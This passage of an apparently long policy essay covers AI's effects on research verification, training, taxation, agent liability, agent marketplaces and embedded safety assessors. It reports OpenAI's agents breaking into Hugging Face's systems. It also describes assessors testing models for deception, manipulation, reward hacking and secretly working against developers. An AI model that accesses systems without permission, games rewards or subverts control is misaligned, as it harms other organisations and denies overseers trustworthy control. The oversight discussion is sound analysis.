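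Such a record would miss the work mathematicians say they value most. Someone who spends a year turning a long AI proof into something students can follow adds nothing to the proof, so a record of how the proof came about wouldn't include them. Tomašev and colleagues also discuss paying for research retroactively, on the grounds that people can agree more easily on what was useful than on what will be. This suits exposition better, since a funder could wait to see whether anyone learned from it. But the mathematician needs a salary in the meantime, and Tomašev and colleagues admit that nobody has an objective way to measure an idea's impact. A university could avoid both problems by hiring some people to explain results and promoting them for doing it well.

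Harris proposes that researchers confirm their findings on held-out data, which are kept private. These data would also need rules for their use. At the usual 5% threshold, an agent that can submit 20 independent variations of a false idea has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. The keeper of the data would therefore have to make researchers register the exact test in advance, allow one attempt per idea and replace the data once enough people had used them. Holding data back would be difficult in medicine. Tomašev and colleagues point out that more personalized treatments already divide patients into groups that may be too small for a reliable trial. Reserving some of the patients' data for confirmation would make the groups smaller still.

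### Who will train the checkers?

All of this assumes there will still be people who can tell good research from bad, even as AI takes over the work that used to train them. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that habitual reliance on AI can also make people less creative, but they don't offer a solution.

Employers used to get training almost free, because junior staff did useful work while they learned. Suppose a junior analyst costs a firm $60,000 a year and does work worth $50,000. Training the analyst costs the firm $10,000. If AI can do the same work for $5,000, the analyst's work is worth only that much to the firm, and the training costs $55,000. Rivals can still hire the analyst away after the training, so few firms will want to pay. Governments, professions or groups of employers would have to share the cost, as already happens with doctors in many countries.

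Students would also need tasks that teach them something even when AI could do them faster. They could attempt a problem alone before seeing the AI's answer, then find the mistakes in that answer. Repeating other people's experiments would be a good entry-level job, since it is well defined, teaches laboratory skills and provides checks that science needs. Paying people to verify results could therefore help train them too, at least until robots can repeat experiments more cheaply.

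### If AI systems become the main producers

If AI replaced existing institutions as the main producer, people would mostly own AI, benefit from what it produces, monitor it for problems, and set its aims. Ownership and benefits would have to provide the income that wages provide now.

Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, compares three economic periods. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarce and population grew until the typical worker earned just enough to survive. Industry then made labor the scarce input, and pay rose about twentyfold along with output. In the third period, with AGI, Korinek expects labor to stop being the scarce input because, as in Restrepo's model, machines can do any job and keep getting more plentiful. Ownership of machines could then matter as much as ownership of land did in the first period, when land was the most valuable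 input and its owners lived well while most people didn't.

### Funds, dividends and taxes

A public fund would make everyone a part owner. Senator Bernie Sanders published a bill for one in June 2026. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes it as a tax on AI companies that would pay for dividends, housing and other public needs. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of such ideas, includes a proposal for companies to pay the tax in shares, so the public would own part of them directly.

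Shares in AI companies have an advantage over a fixed payment because their value depends on which outcome occurs. In a country that produces $80,000 per person a year, where AI companies' profits are 1% of output, a fund that owns a tenth of the companies could pay each person $80 a year. If output tripled and those profits rose to half of it, the same stake could pay $12,000. The government wouldn't need to predict the outcome, but it would need to acquire the shares early, while they were cheap and people still had the political power to insist on it.

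Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that Anthropic and OpenAI may like this idea as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. A government that owns a tenth of a company loses money when it regulates the company strictly. The profits from AI could also end up elsewhere, for instance with chipmakers or firms that use AI. A fund that held shares in the whole economy would reduce both problems, but would pay out less if AI companies did capture most of the gains.

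A legislature can cut a dividend established by law, and people who no longer work can't strike in protest. Shares that people own outright would be harder to take away, but some people would sell theirs early and have none left when they needed the income.

Taxes don't require the government to own anything, but today's tax systems rely heavily on wages. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) reproduces a formula by Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labor, as a share of output:

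$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is capital's share of income, and $\varepsilon$ measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and labor earns 60% of income, the maximum is 46% of output. If labor's share falls to 10%, the maximum is 9.5%, which wouldn't pay for a modern welfare state.

As long as people buy most of what the economy produces, the paper favors taxes on consumption, including a tax on tokens, the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads or writes. AI companies already bill many customers by the token, and the tax would be added to the bill. If AI systems later used most resources themselves, the government would instead have to decide how much of their capital to "harvest".

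Tokens are awkward to tax. A company could redesign its models to use fewer, longer tokens and pay less tax for the same service, and someone who runs a model on their own computer isn't billed for tokens. The paper proposes a three-stage audit to enforce the tax, but *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* notes that AI is harder to tax than a factory robot because it is intangible and easy to move. A tax on compute would be easier to collect because data centers stay in place, although companies might build new ones abroad.

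How a government spends tax revenue may matter as much as what it taxes. In the model in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a tax on capital, including compute and robots, reduces inequality in the short run if the revenue goes to everyone as a basic income. The tax reduces inequality less if the revenue subsidizes wages, and increases it if the revenue subsidizes AI. A country that taxed data centers to support its own AI industry could therefore increase inequality among its citizens.

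### Who answers for an AI agent?

Suppose a factory's AI purchasing agent orders 10,000 defective valves from another company's AI sales agent. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) lists seven possible causes of such failures, including a faulty model, bad data from a user, and hacking by another agent. The failure could also come from how several agents interacted, even if each one followed its instructions. The paper therefore proposes that the law treat a coordinated group of agents as one accountable entity, much as it treats a corporation. The factory could then sue the group without proving which agent made the mistake.

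Someone would have to know which agents belonged to the group. The same proposal gives every agent a permanent digital identifier and signed credentials. A marketplace might issue a credential to a sales agent after a hundred successful deliveries. A purchasing agent could then verify the signature and rely on the credential as far as it trusts the marketplace. Regulators could revoke the credentials of agents that break the rules, and might ban transactions with unregistered agents. If a system gives each person a share of something, users would also have to prove that they are unique human beings, perhaps with an iris scan or by having people who already know them vouch for them. Otherwise one user could claim many shares by creating multiple accounts.

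A corporation has assets that a court can seize to pay damages, but a group of agents might own nothing, and its operator could delete it and start another the next day. The law would have to make the owners pay or require the group to carry insurance. Insurance seems the better option when there are several owners, because an owner whose agent behaved properly wouldn't have to pay for harm caused by the others' agents. A drawback of compulsory identification is that records for tracing every agent can also be used to learn a great deal about the people who use them.

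### A separate economy for agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* is mainly about the "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with each other. Tomašev and colleagues classify these economies by whether somebody designed them or they emerged as people adopted agents, and by their permeability, meaning how easily events inside them affect the human economy and vice versa.

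| | Mostly sealed off | Open to the human economy |
|---|---|---|
| Designed | A test market whose credits buy nothing outside | A market for public compute, with limits on exchanging credits for money |
| Emerged without a plan | Agents trading favors that no human business accepts as payment | Shopping and sales agents using ordinary money |

"Virtual Agent Economies" argues that the world is heading towards an economy of AI agents that nobody planned and that is closely connected to the human economy. It warns of failures like the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped cause a sudden collapse in share prices. If agents ran supply chains as well as share trading, a similar failure could stop deliveries before anyone understood it. A separate currency for agents could help contain the damage, because regulators could slow down its exchange for dollars while they looked for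 the cause. But a company that adopted this barrier alone would lose business to rivals whose agents could trade freely, so companies would have to agree on it or governments would have to impose it.

Inside the sandbox, Tomašev and colleagues would auction shared resources and give each user an equal budget. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Suppose Ana and Ben each get 100 credits, and a city offers 10 hours of fast computing and 10 hours in a robot laboratory. Ana's agent bids 80 credits for computing and 20 for the laboratory, and Ben's agent does the opposite. Bids for each resource total 100 credits, so an hour of either costs 10. Ana gets eight hours of computing and two in the laboratory, and Ben gets the reverse.

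The result passes what Dworkin calls the envy test, because neither Ana nor Ben would prefer the other's share. Both had the same budget and faced the same prices, so Ana could have bought what Ben bought but chose something else. Agents can also trade over time. If two people want the same hotel room, one agent can give it up in return for credits and later spend them on something its user cares about more.

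Giving AI agents equal budgets doesn't make them equally good. Tomašev and colleagues cite a study in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users. A better agent could also guess when prices were about to fall. People who don't use an agent would get nothing unless someone bid on their behalf.

The designers also have to decide how permeable to make the system, that is, whether people can buy credits with money. If they can, the rich will buy more and the budgets will stop being equal. If they can't, the auction remains fair, but it covers only whatever the government or a company has put into the pool. The auction is therefore a good way to share a public resource, such as a national computing center, but it can't replace an income well, because Ben can't pay the rent with laboratory time. Tomašev and colleagues recommend small trials first, for instance with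 a university's energy grid or a farming district's water, which would show fairly cheaply whether the agents behave as the theory predicts.

### How an AI scientist would buy an experiment

Tomašev and colleagues apply the same approach to science in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. In their market, an AI scientist would have to decide whether a test is worth its price. Tests can be expensive, and the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years.

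An agent first records its idea, so that nobody can later dispute who had it. Other agents then bet credits on whether the idea will work, and their bets set its price. A laboratory that considers the odds good enough can buy a license and run the test, and the operator of the agent that had the idea earns a share if the test succeeds. A company with plenty of compute but no laboratory could specialize in ideas, while a robot laboratory could specialize in testing them.

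Laboratory time needs a combinatorial auction, which lets an agent bid for a bundle of resources and pay only if it gets all of them. Suppose an experiment is worth $10,000 to an agent and requires both an hour on a spectrometer and a rare chemical. If the two were auctioned separately, the agent might pay $6,000 for the hour and then lose the chemical to a higher bidder, leaving it with an hour it can't use.

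Data would come in four tiers:

| Data | How an agent gets them |
|---|---|
| Published papers and public databases | Free |
| Data that a group of institutions shares | Through membership, with a log of who looked at what |
| A company's private experiments | For a fee per question |
| Medical records and genomes | Never directly; the hospital's own agent runs the analysis and returns a summary |

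Laboratories would also use the market to sell the results of failed experiments, which scientists seldom publish. Selling them is difficult because a buyer who learns that a chemical didn't work no longer has a reason to pay for the information. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that laboratories publish a coded fingerprint of each experiment, so that an agent planning the same one would find a match and could pay to see the result. Since paying for failures encourages people to produce them, laboratories would put down a deposit and lose it if an audit found that the experiment was fake or pointless.

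A market directs research toward whoever can pay, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. Their example is tropical diseases, which get little research money because most of the patients are poor. To correct for this, they would add public compute for basic research, a small levy on commercial discoveries and guaranteed rewards for neglected treatments. With enough of these corrections, public bodies would again decide which research matters, as grant agencies do now. The market would still be useful for scheduling machines and sharing data, which committees do slowly.

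A digital ledger also can't verify that an experiment took place. Instruments could sign their measurements electronically, but someone could still put the wrong sample in the machine. An auction can decide who gets to use a robot laboratory, but it doesn't add laboratories. High prices might lead investors to build more, though they can't increase the number of volunteers for clinical trials.

### Outside assessors inside AI companies

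Oversight is necessary in both outcomes. If people remain the main producers, they need to know when they can trust the AI they use. If AI replaces them, oversight is one of the few kinds of influence they have left. In the autumn of 2026, two AI companies began letting outsiders work inside them, as both had promised in September after news that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

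Anthropic went first, on October 15. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company explains that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Only METR has employee-like access. Other evaluators get less, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

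OpenAI followed on November 16 with four assessors, named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, is looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help debug training, and its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

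The clearest comparison is between METR's terms at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four questions about whether models subvert control |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
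| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Substantive talks only with pre-approved staff unless OpenAI is involved |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| Right to object | Can publicly question redactions | Can explain how redactions and other limits affect its conclusions |

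The rules about staff are the most important difference. Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Access to employees matters because they can point out problems that an outsider wouldn't think to look for. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

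Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the program doesn't keep this promise, which seems right. One strength of OpenAI's approach, which Anthropic's lacks so far, is that several organizations with different methods are looking at related questions. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research stresses its right to explain publicly what it couldn't examine, so readers should at least be able to see the gaps.

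A more basic weakness of both programs is that the companies choose their assessors and set the terms, so an assessor who wants another invitation has a reason to soften criticism. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest. A regulator could remove much of it by assigning the assessors and paying them from a common fee. Frontier models are also becoming harder to monitor, so a short visit with access to a few selected records may reveal less each year.

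None of these assessors examines the institutions that use AI. A tax office or a journal that lets agents make its decisions needs someone to check how well they do that particular job. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes three levels of checking for agent markets, and an office could use the same ones. AI overseers watch everything, a second set of automated systems investigates what they flag, and people review the difficult cases. If agents make a million decisions a day, the first level flags 1% and the second settles 99% of those, people have to review 100. About 13 reviewers could do that if each case took an hour. But they would see only what the lower levels sent up, and the AI overseers might miss the same errors as the agents. The office should also give its reviewers a random sample of unflagged decisions.

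### Should a funder train fewer doctoral students?

A science agency that pays for 1,000 new doctoral students a year might consider cutting that number to 500. A doctorate takes about five years, so students who start in 2027 will finish around 2032, when AI might need many more expert supervisors or hardly any.

Suppose each doctorate costs the agency $300,000. Each additional scientist's work will be worth $1 million over a career if people are still essential to research in 2032, and nothing if they aren't. The agency should keep the extra 500 places if the chance that people remain essential is above 30%, even if it thinks replacement is more likely than not.

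This calculation leaves out the earnings students give up, so an agency that relies on it is taking risks with their careers. If each student gives up $200,000, the full cost is $500,000 and the necessary probability rises to 50%.

Letting students leave early with a useful qualification can lower the threshold again. Suppose they can leave after two years, when $200,000 of the full cost has been spent, and it is clear by then which outcome is coming. The agency and the students then risk $200,000 for the chance of a net gain of $500,000, which is worthwhile if people have at least a 29% chance of remaining essential. These figures are invented, and the $1 million is the least certain of them. Two years may also be too short to settle the question. Still, making it easy to leave could help more than choosing exactly the right number of places.

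The agency shouldn't treat every subject alike, because people look much more likely to remain essential in experimental biology than in mathematics, even if the agency's threshold is the same for both. It should also count the benefits of a doctorate besides research, since universities educate citizens and teachers as well as scientists. Cutting places is harder to undo than keeping them. If the agency trains too many students, it can admit fewer the next year, but if it trains too few, it will have to wait at least five years for more, and some of the people who could have taught them may have left by then.

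### Which measures survive a wrong forecast?

The same reasoning applies to the other measures. The most dangerous are hard to reverse and help only if one particular forecast is right.

| Group | Measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Useful in both outcomes | Paid replication and held-out data | False findings waste laboratory time whoever produces them |
| | Independent assessors with broad access | People need to know what AI systems do, whether as users or as overseers |
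| | Identification and insurance for AI agents | Injured people need someone to sue |
| | Bundle auctions for laboratory time | Human scientists can bid too |
| Useful mainly under enhancement | Paid training for junior staff | It supplies the experts who direct and check AI |
| | Promotion for checking and supervising | It rewards the work that limits output |
| Useful mainly under replacement | A public stake in AI companies | It pays little unless AI earns much of the income |
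| | A large universal dividend | It replaces wages that most people would still have under enhancement |
| Harmful if the forecast is wrong | Deep cuts in doctoral places | If people remain essential, the shortage lasts for years |
| | A heavy tax on all automation | Under enhancement, it discourages tools that make workers more productive |
| | Research records that only agents can read | If people still have to check the work, they can't |
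| | Removing human approval from official decisions | If the AI proves unreliable, the staff who could take over may have gone |
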